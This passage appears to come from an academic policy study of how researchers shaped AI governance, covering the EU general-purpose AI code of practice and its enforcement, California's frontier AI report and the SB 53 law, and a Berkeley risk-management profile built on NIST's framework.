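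Under the final code, companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission also listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. A company therefore cannot ignore discrimination, but it can more easily conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

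The final list emphasizes dangers to public safety, which makes it closer to the July 2023 paper than to the April brief. Anderljung should not get the credit for this, because he was a vice-chair of the group on governance and a different group handled risk assessment. Cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control were also standard topics in the international reports the experts relied on.

The experts also did not have complete control over the list. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the definition of systemic risk applies to all developers, including those that do not sign the code. It suggested that parts of the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines. Drafting an official text gave the academics more direct influence than publishing a paper would have, but officials could still decide to handle a subject themselves.

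### Complaints from both sides

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, published an investigation of the drafting in April 2025. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The Commission denied that the companies had privileged access.

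The record supports part of the complaint. Developers could attend the same meetings as everyone else, but the chairs also held separate workshops for them in each drafting round. The first was in October 2024, before the first draft appeared, and the European Commission had scheduled the fourth for March 2025. The chairs did not announce plans for additional workshops with civil society and downstream industry until the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

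The European Commission explained the difference by describing developers as the "main addressees" of the code, since they would have to carry out its commitments. It said officials also took minutes of the workshops to share with all participants. Other groups could then see what companies had argued, though usually too late to answer in the same meeting.

The experts' own explanations show that developers' arguments changed the code, though this does not establish whether the workshops did. The first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for internal decisions, and to send it before making those decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it, so the experts dropped the requirement that the two reports match. After developers objected that an early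 deadline might look like a requirement to get approval, the experts also made the report due only when the company released the model.

Other groups also won changes. Various participants asked for more detail on protecting whistleblowers, and the second draft set out companies' main duties and encouraged small companies to adopt similar protections. Developers also sent written comments, so it is difficult to tell what they gained from the workshops. The main benefit may have been the chance to answer the drafters' questions on the spot, which leaves little evidence in a published text.

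Some writers sympathetic to industry made the opposite complaint, that developers had too small a part. Companies that signed the EU's earlier code on disinformation had helped to write it, whereas AI developers could advise the drafters of the AI code but not decide on its wording. The experts implied a reply when they described their role, which was supposed to be independent of the companies. Companies still had a strong bargaining position, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been of little use.

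Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, withdrew from the process because it thought the drafts neglected the public's access to reliable information. The wording of the risk list gives this view some support. The first draft mentioned "loss of trust in the media" as an example of harm from persuasion and manipulation. The second still covered election interference and distorted public debate, but no longer mentioned the media. Leaving made the organisation's objection more visible, but meant it could no longer comment on later wording.

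The AI Office's use of consultants also caused a dispute. It had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were about to complain about the consultancies' conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups claimed that the Commission had not responded to their concerns. Even consultants who write none of the text can influence which arguments the drafters notice, for instance by sorting or summarising hundreds of comments.

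It is unclear how that complaint ended. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into the use of AI in the EU administration, and none is about the consultants. The Ombudsman may have closed the case by then or never opened an inquiry, so the complaint shows only that campaigners suspected a conflict of interest.

One of the three inquiries concerns the content of the code. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code allows exemptions from the Act's duty to keep up-to-date information on the energy used in developing a model. If the code is more lenient than the Act, a company could follow the code and still break the law. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She later asked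 the Commission for more clarity, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

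Kaplan had a point that the code goes further than the Act, at least in its detail. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, for example. But Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign, and the other large American developers evidently thought the benefits of signing outweighed the drawbacks.

News reports from August 2026 about a code with more than 180 signatories refer to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content (Help Net Security).

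The list of signatories is only moderate evidence that the code requires much of companies. Several signatories had already made similar promises to the White House in 2023, so some of the code's commitments required little extra from them. Companies may also sign because they expect to influence how officials interpret the text. Signatories have had a formal opportunity to do so in the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss the code with the AI Office.

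### The code in the regulator's hands

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and issue fines. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser.

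The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests himself.

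One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In another set, on safety and security, the AI Office asked companies about their security, their monitoring of models after release and their use of independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name these companies, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

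The question about external evaluations is the best sign that the experts' work has affected enforcement. Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying outside evaluators, and the experts spent three drafts working out when companies should use them. A year after they finished, the regulator was asking companies about this. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Act's introductory text already mentions external testing, and the AI Office could have decided to ask about it on its own. If the experts had failed, the Commission could also have written its own rules under Article 56, which would probably have included some outside testing but perhaps not the same exemptions.

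Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, the chapters have become a benchmark even for companies that rejected them, such as Meta, although the code is not binding.

The AI Office does not appear to have replaced the 2025 text, but it has been refining how companies should read it. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials said that data on how people use a model can form part of the monitoring the code requires after release. They also said that companies could rely on clauses about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* covers the meeting in detail. Such interpretations can make a commitment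 stricter or looser without a redraft, and outsiders do not get three public drafts to comment on, as they did for the code.

The code was meant to make the Act's short duties easier to follow, but some parts of it still needed explanation more than a year after publication. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires companies to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. The study analyses the legal meaning of these terms, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist.

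Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that there have been complaints within the EU about the pace of enforcement and the resources available for it. Resources matter particularly for the safety chapter, because a regulator needs skilled staff to judge whether a company's tests were good enough.

There is little evidence that companies have changed what they do. The requests to more than 30 companies show that many developers had still not published a proper summary of their training data a year after the duty took effect. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI, a signatory, had described how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the code. A company can align with a code by changing its practices or by pointing out that its existing ones already fit. OpenAI had published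 its own safety framework in 2023, and the experts acknowledged drawing on "industry best practice" in their drafts, so the companies probably also influenced the code.

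## A commissioned report and California's frontier AI law

In California, academics wrote a report at the governor's request and legislators decided how to use it, whereas the EU's experts drafted the code of practice themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models. The academics published the report in June 2025, and on 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

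Officials say the law builds on the report, and parts of the bill copy it almost word for word. But many of the law's main ideas were in SB 1047 before anyone commissioned the report. Advocacy groups sponsored the new bill, and companies got it changed. The report probably did more to make a law acceptable to Newsom than to determine what the law required.

### The bill that Newsom rejected

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down before training it, and would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm before releasing it. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required independent audits, and set up a state board to oversee the rules.

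The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the penalties in its analysis for a July hearing on SB 53. If a model caused deaths or damaged property, for example, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a model with computing costs of $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat offence.

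In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a bill aimed only at the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold even basic uses of a large model to strict standards, whether or not the setting was risky. He wrote that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

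### Twenty-three authors and no serving officials

Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors, all with posts at one of these three institutions. None is listed as a serving official or a company employee. The report was therefore commissioned by a practitioner but, unlike the ICO's guidance, not written with one. Its authors also had no company colleagues to satisfy, as there were on the July 2023 paper on frontier models.

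The group circulated a draft dated 18 March 2025. Its 24 outside reviewers included Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, who were then helping to draft the EU code. The group also invited comments through a form. The final report of 17 June has a section on the comments and the changes the group made, although the group had no legal duty to respond, unlike a US federal agency proposing a rule. Some commenters warned that qualified outside evaluators were scarce, had no agreed standards, and struggled to get access to models. This warning came up again when legislators considered audits.

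The authors also added newer evidence. In April, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies had a commercial interest in appearing capable and careful, but they also took a legal and political risk by admitting that their products might be dangerous.

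Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles and said that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. They still narrowed the choices, which Pielke's honest broker would not do, by recommending more transparency, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent assessment of risks, and by presenting the principles as a package. They advocated a type of law and left legislators to choose the deadlines, fines and exemptions.

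### Lessons from tobacco, energy and the internet

Three historical cases support much of the argument. The first is the internet, whose early designers made technical choices that persisted after new risks appeared. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should consider safety early, because later changes are harder.

In the second case, tobacco companies knew more than the public about the dangers of smoking and suppressed independent research. This left consumers less able to make informed choices, weakened states' attempts to protect them and led to expensive lawsuits. The report concludes from this that AI developers should disclose what they know about their models' risks.

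The third case is the energy industry. Oil companies' own documents described the risks of climate change, partly on the basis of simulations, long before the worst effects could be observed. The authors argue that disclosure alone might not have been enough, because a company with a financial interest in the findings should not be the only one to assess the risks. They therefore want outsiders to check AI developers' claims, an approach they call "trust but verify".

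The report also briefly describes pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation supported both innovation and public trust. It adds that AI companies may not have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies did, and that many have already published safety policies.

The tobacco and energy cases are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know, but weaker evidence about how often early warnings are right, because the warnings in both cases proved correct. To estimate how much regulation an uncertain danger deserves, one would also want cases in which experts feared a new technology that turned out to be fairly safe. The positive examples are not such cases, since cars, pesticides and badly built houses really were dangerous.

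### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom's demand for evidence was part of a wider dispute. Opponents of AI safety laws often say that researchers know too little about catastrophic risks to justify regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They also point out that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks.

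Bommasani and colleagues keep the term "evidence-based" but define evidence broadly enough to meet much of this criticism. Their definition covers past harms, simulations, attempts to make models misbehave and comparisons with other industries. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

They take their account of the problem from the international AI safety report that Bengio chaired, which describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden improvement in AI may leave them no time to act. According to the international report, the evidence of harm is clear for scams, bias and privacy violations, but still incomplete for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, which were among the main worries behind SB 1047.

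The report recommends starting with rules that produce evidence. If a state requires developers to report serious incidents and the risks turn out to be small, companies will have filled in some unnecessary forms. If the risks are large, officials will learn about them earlier and can pass stricter laws. This is a fairly strong argument for reporting duties, because it doesn't depend on knowing how large the risks are. But it doesn't fully resolve the dilemma, because a report filed after the first biological attack would come too late for the victims, and a disclosure duty doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

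The broad definition also makes "evidence-based" a poor guide for legislators choosing between policies. If an analogy with tobacco counts as evidence, supporters of almost any policy can use the term. Bommasani and colleagues do offer one stricter test, which is to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Both sides of the debate over SB 53 later used this test.

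### Sentences that moved into the bill

SB 53 began as a smaller bill. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), before the final report appeared. Even in July, its official subject line listed only foundation models, whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

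Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, linked these amendments to the bill's rules on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. The timing suggests that the report influenced the bill, but the draft had been available to legislators since March, and Wiener could have adapted some of these rules from SB 1047.

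The bill's wording is better evidence. The July text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, opens with a list of findings. Five of them repeat or closely follow sentences from the report's summary. For example, the report's sixth principle begins "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" and calls these "key instruments to increase transparency". The bill has the same sentence without "third-party evaluations".

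Somebody evidently copied the sentence and removed the one item that the bill did not require. Peculiar matches like this make text tracing persuasive, and this one shows that the drafters decided against mandatory audits before companies lobbied in late summer. But a bill's findings only explain why legislators want the law. The copying therefore proves that the drafters used the report to justify the bill, but it is weaker evidence of where they got the companies' duties.

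### Where the July amendments came from

The committee agreed further amendments with Wiener in July and presented them as incorporating additional recommendations from the report. Its own explanations point to several other sources:

- **Capability thresholds.** Developers would have to disclose the level of ability at which they consider a model dangerous. The committee based this on statements by Google and OpenAI that the report had quoted. The idea therefore came from company practice, and the report brought it to the committee's attention.
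- **Urgent reports.** Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The committee proposed this after comparing SB 53's 15-day deadline with the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision.
- **Company revenue.** The main duties would apply only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The committee cited the report's doubts about relying on computing power alone, but attributed the figure to a proposal by Anthropic.
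- **Audits.** From 2030, independent auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own protocol. Here the committee quoted the report at length, though both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also required audits.

The revenue test is the oddest case. The committee took the report's criticism of a different threshold as a reason to add it, although the report also advised against this kind of test. In a passage that the Chamber of Commerce quoted to legislators, the authors warned that thresholds based on a company's general characteristics could miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and include large companies that were only experimenting with AI.

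The incident-reporting rules follow the report more closely. Bommasani and colleagues recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and lets the public report them too. SB 1047 would also have required developers to report incidents, within 72 hours, so the report's main contribution was probably voluntary reporting.

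Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and matched four of the report's recommendations to parts of the bill. They also traced some of the required disclosures to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that the report cites. Academics can therefore influence a law through their earlier work as well as through a commissioned report, which may give legislators a reason to look at that work.

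### From recommendation to law

The bill changed again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in a second analysis that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the report's recommendations with SB 1047, with SB 53 after the committee's July amendments, and with the final law.

| Report's recommendation | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
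|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose how developers assess and reduce risks | Safety protocol, public in redacted form | Detailed protocol, and a report on each new model | Less detailed framework, with summaries for each new model | Adopted, then weakened |
| Mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; the public may report | Same deadlines, but fewer incidents count | Adopted, then weakened |
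| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that may break no law | Protects employees who report violations of the bill | Protects employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks | Protects only employees who work on safety risks | Partly adopted |
| Independent assessment of risks | Independent audits | Annual audits from 2030 | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors | Not required |
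| Thresholds that can change as technology does | State board can change them | Attorney General can change them | Department of Technology advises; legislature decides | Weakened |

Some of the September changes matter a good deal. If hackers copied a frontier model from a developer's servers, the July text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days. Under the final law, a theft counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. Officials may therefore not learn of a theft while there is still time to prevent the harm, which defeats much of the purpose of a system meant to produce evidence.

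The whistleblower provisions also became narrower. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law, so an employee who reported this might have no protection. SB 53 addresses that problem for employees whose job involves safety risks. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill no longer covers outside auditors or people hired to attack a model to find its flaws. These people are among the most likely to discover that a company has described its tests inaccurately.

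Developers also no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, for example to write software or do research. Instead, they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The summaries still give officials some information about unreleased models, which was one of the report's concerns, but outside researchers can't check them.

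*Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, lists 13 recent amendments, nearly all of which loosened the bill. The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Companies below the threshold that train frontier models still have to report incidents and publish basic information, such as a model's release date and intended uses, but they don't need a safety framework. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments tightened the bill in one respect, by expressly requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks as well as write, implement and publish them.

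The committee's description of the bill became more modest too. In July it wrote that SB 53 incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the report, but by September this had become "some" of them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote only that the bill "attempts to implement some of those recommendations".

### Opponents quote the report too

The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups also used the report. They said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators changed it, and argued that the bill departed from the report's findings. They quoted the report's warnings about thresholds, its advice to take care when disclosing specific vulnerabilities, and its test of marginal risk.

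They had a good point about thresholds, because the final law does what the report advised against. But their argument that the law should cover dangerous models from small companies is in tension with their complaints about the cost of complying, since a law based only on risk could cover more companies. They may have sincerely preferred such a law, or they may have used the report because Newsom's allies could not easily dismiss it.

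Their argument about marginal risk may have influenced the law. In July, the business groups urged legislators to follow the report's test more closely. The September text excludes risks from information a model provides if people can already get it elsewhere in much the same form. If a chatbot repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, for instance, that information does not count towards a catastrophic risk. The exemption fits the report's test well, but SB 1047 had contained a similar one, so legislators did not need the report to think of it.

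This makes it harder to count what was "adopted". The report could have strengthened the bill in July, when the committee quoted it to support audits, and helped to narrow it in September, when opponents quoted it in their own arguments. In Weiss's terms, both sides used the research tactically. A long report with general principles is easy to use this way, because nearly every side can find something in it to quote and its authors have declined to say which bill they prefer.

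### Would Newsom have signed without it?

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as "responsive to the recommendations in the report". In a joint statement on the same page, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar say, with more restraint, that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

These statements show the second degree of effect, citation by officials, and the copied findings show the third. Some of the report's content also became binding, although that content is hard to separate from what SB 1047 had already proposed. None of this shows that the law would have been different without the report. Everyone involved had a reason to emphasize the connection. Wiener and the sponsors needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, so it helped to present the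 new bill as the product of his own working group. Newsom could present his signature as the result of careful study rather than a change of mind.

The case that the report had a large effect on the law's content is fairly weak. Without it, Wiener would still have had SB 1047, the sponsors' advice and the RAISE Act. He could also have drawn on companies' existing practices. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that its requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The report may have added the voluntary reporting channel, some of the disclosures about internal use and the emphasis on protecting whistleblowers who report risks. It also gave legislators reasons to require audits, but they then removed that requirement.

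The report more plausibly affected whether any law could pass. The legislature had already approved a stricter bill in 2024, so its members needed little persuading. The obstacle was Newsom, who had chosen the report's leaders and asked for the evidence himself. Once they had recommended transparency rules, he would have found it awkward to say that such rules lacked a scientific basis.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. SB 53 is in some ways even narrower, because it reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. It also demands less of companies than SB 1047 did. It does not ban risky releases, require audits or create a new regulator, and its fines are much smaller. This suggests that the lighter duties mattered to him at least as much as the new evidence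 did.

Newsom might have signed a bill with these lighter duties even if no academic had written anything. His office said the law was particularly important because the federal government had failed to pass one. Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", so Newsom's staff could have obtained the changes they wanted directly.

Newsom might not have signed the law without the report, even if he used it mainly to justify a decision he already wanted to make. If he was willing to sign a light law but feared that companies would accuse him of giving in to speculation, a report from well-known academics would have made signing easier to defend. Weiss's category of symbolic use covers this case, even though the report would have affected the decision.

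Several of the report's authors work at the University of California, which supported SB 53 and could host CalCompute under it. This slightly qualifies the academics' independence, but they wrote in their own capacity, and the committee traced CalCompute to SB 1047 rather than to the report, so there is little reason to think the university's interest shaped their recommendations.

### The missing audits

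Audits are the clearest case of a recommendation that legislators considered and then dropped. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers cannot fully understand their models' risks on their own, though they did not set out an audit requirement like the committee's. They saw outsiders as more numerous and more diverse, with fewer commercial ties to the developer. They also recommended a "safe harbor" that would legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith, but SB 53 does not provide one.

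The main practical objection was the shortage of auditors, which commenters had raised in the spring. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the law could help solve it. If developers had to hire auditors from 2030, auditing firms would have about four years to train staff and could count on customers. This is a reasonable argument, since few people will start an auditing business if nobody has to buy audits. The EU's experts dealt with the same shortage through an exemption, while California's legislators removed the requirement altogether.

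Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and publish a summary of how much they were involved in assessing each new model. It can comply by saying they were not involved at all, though public criticism may discourage that answer.

In July 2025 the committee named three other California bills that dealt with AI audits, AB 1018, SB 420 and AB 1405, and noted that the shortage of auditors had come up in those debates too. A law that only registers auditors or sets standards for them would make audits more trustworthy, but it would not replace the audit requirement that SB 53 lost. To do that, it would have to require developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor and let the auditor see enough to judge whether the developers had followed their own frameworks.

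SB 53 gives the state two regular occasions to reconsider its approach. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of critical incidents each year. By the same date, the Department of Technology must give the legislature its first advice on whether to change which models and developers the law covers. If developers report very few incidents, the summary alone will not show whether their models are safe or whether the law's definitions excluded most of what went wrong.

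## Public comments and academic companions to US federal guidance

In California and the EU, officials asked academics to write for them, but researchers can try to influence a US federal agency without an invitation. They can send a public comment when the agency asks for views, as thousands of people and organisations have done on AI, or write their own guidance to go with the agency's, as a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has done. Neither route gives researchers a say over the official text, and so far there is little evidence that either has changed federal AI policy.

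### What an agency owes to commenters

Courts enforce a federal agency's duty to answer comments on a binding rule. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) describes how their view of this duty has changed. For decades, judges considered an agency's answers when deciding whether a rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal test for an unreasonable decision. About a decade ago, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described answering comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on federal rule-making.

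Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report incidents within 15 days, and a university sends data showing that most companies need 20 days to confirm what happened. The agency may keep the 15-day deadline, but it should explain why. If it doesn't, a company that dislikes the rule can cite the missing explanation in court. Officials therefore have a strong reason to respond to the university even if they disagree with it.

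Much federal work on AI produces no binding rule. An agency may seek early views through a request for information, then issue a report or guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a technical agency, not a regulator, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST has published drafts of its AI guidance and organised a public working group on generative AI. But if it ignores a good comment on voluntary guidance, the commenter has no binding rule to challenge.

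### Berkeley adapts NIST's framework

NIST wrote its framework for all kinds of AI systems. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying risks in context), Measure (assessing the system) and Manage (deciding what to do about the risks). Each function lists numbered outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and a separate playbook suggests how. This advice is too general for some purposes, because a company that trains a frontier model has to consider risks that don't arise with a simple tool for sorting invoices.

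In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) explain what each outcome in NIST's framework means for developers of general-purpose models. (A "profile" is a version of the framework for a particular technology or use.) They add their own advice, reproduce the most relevant suggestions from NIST's playbook and list further reading. For a few outcomes, such as defining a system's business value, they have nothing to add.

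They also list nine steps that anyone using the profile should take at a minimum. One is to have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities. Another is to use safeguards throughout the model's life, such as releasing it in stages. For instance, a company that wants to let anyone download its model should first offer it only through controlled access, then release the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) only if no substantial harm has emerged after a sufficient period. The spread of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 shows why this caution makes sense.

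All eight authors had Berkeley affiliations, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work. The authors took comments on drafts from AI developers, civil society, academics and people in government. They thank several researchers from the earlier cases, including Markus Anderljung, Rishi Bommasani and Irene Solaiman, who commented but were not co-authors. The academics were supplementing a government's guidance, and their text has no official standing of its own. In the British health care case, by contrast, NHS Digital wrote an official supplement to York's academic guidance.

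Barrett and colleagues present the profile as "soft law", meaning norms that developers have reasons to follow and that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. The Berkeley team has also called directly for mandatory standards, and for regulators with enough power and money to enforce them, in a policy brief and, a month later, in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* The guidance for companies and the brief for policymakers support each other, because the guidance shows that detailed standards are possible and the brief explains why voluntary ones may not be enough.

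### Deciding in advance what is too dangerous

NIST's outcome Map 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A company could achieve it by recording that it tolerates a great deal of risk. Under the same heading, Barrett and colleagues ask for much more:

- **A limit.** The company should have a policy against developing or deploying models with a substantial probability of severe or catastrophic outcomes that it hasn't adequately reduced. It can express the limit in numbers, in words or both.
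- **Outside standards.** The limit should reflect widely shared ideas of unacceptable risk, as well as the company's own. The authors cite NIST's advice to stop work safely when "catastrophic risks are present", and a G7 code with a similar message.
- **An example.** A company might refuse to build AI agents that are able to cause harm, for instance by manipulating people, if there is a substantial chance that they won't follow human intentions and nobody can reliably prevent or detect this.
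- **A margin of safety.** If a model may have unknown abilities, the company should consider leaving a gap between the worst plausible failure and its limit.
- **Forbidden uses.** The company should prohibit some uses, based partly on the serious misuse it has identified.
- **Steps from NIST's playbook.** The company should define levels of risk and assign oversight to each, consider several sources of risk, and set a maximum above which it won't deploy a system or will withdraw it. It should also review uses for which nobody designed the system, and document its decisions and assumptions.

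"Should" marks a recommendation here. The authors also refer to the July 2023 paper on frontier models, which gave similar advice.

Suppose a company tests whether its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It decides not to release any model if novices using it complete more than 40 per cent of the steps. With its newest model, novices complete 35 per cent, but users may later find better ways to use it. If the company leaves a margin of 10 percentage points, it has to act at 30 per cent, so it holds the model back.

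The paper doesn't supply figures like these, so another company could set its limit at 80 per cent and release a much more dangerous model. The only check on this is vague advice to consider widely shared ideas of unacceptable risk. The UK government's 2023 paper had the same weakness. Still, a written limit gives employees and outsiders something specific to hold a company to.

### Did NIST take anything from Berkeley?

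Four of the Berkeley group's eight authors published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* in 2022, a year before NIST's finished framework named catastrophic risks as a reason to stop development. The work came early enough to have influenced NIST, but the shared idea is weak evidence that it did, because many other people had been warning about catastrophic risks from AI.

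NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, can also be checked for borrowing, since the first version of the Berkeley profile came out in November 2023. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as separate from NIST's profile, though they aimed to "complement and inform" it. NIST's wording on unacceptable risk moved away from theirs, from "catastrophic risks are present" in the 2023 framework to "large-scale risks could occur" in the 2024 profile. The Berkeley authors still wrote about catastrophic outcomes in 2025.

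The clearest borrowing was by the Berkeley authors, who added actions and resources from NIST's 2024 profile to version 1.1 of their own, published in January 2025. None of this shows that NIST cited or adopted their work. To test for adoption, researchers could check NIST's later texts for the more distinctive parts of the Berkeley profile, such as its pairing of a margin of safety with a list of forbidden uses. Even then, NIST might have taken the margin of safety from ordinary engineering, as Barrett and colleagues did.

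The profile could also have an effect without NIST's help if companies use it. The researchers tested it retrospectively on existing models and published a document that links its advice to the EU AI Act and other rules. The document might help companies that have to comply with the Act, but it doesn't show whether anyone has followed the advice.

By 2026, part of the 2025 profile was out of date because it still listed the reporting duties in President Biden's revoked executive order. It had also left detailed advice on AI agents for later, because too little was known about how they worked in practice. In February 2026, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a separate 67-page profile for agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). A university can respond to new technology this quickly partly because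 it doesn't need anyone's approval, but that also means no company has to follow what it publishes.

### What 2,664 comments cite

Most researchers who contribute to federal AI policy do so by sending a comment, which is simpler than writing a profile. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the evidence in such comments. They searched the Federal Register for dockets, the files in which an agency collects documents and comments on a proposal or request. They chose 40 dockets, spanning 10 agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

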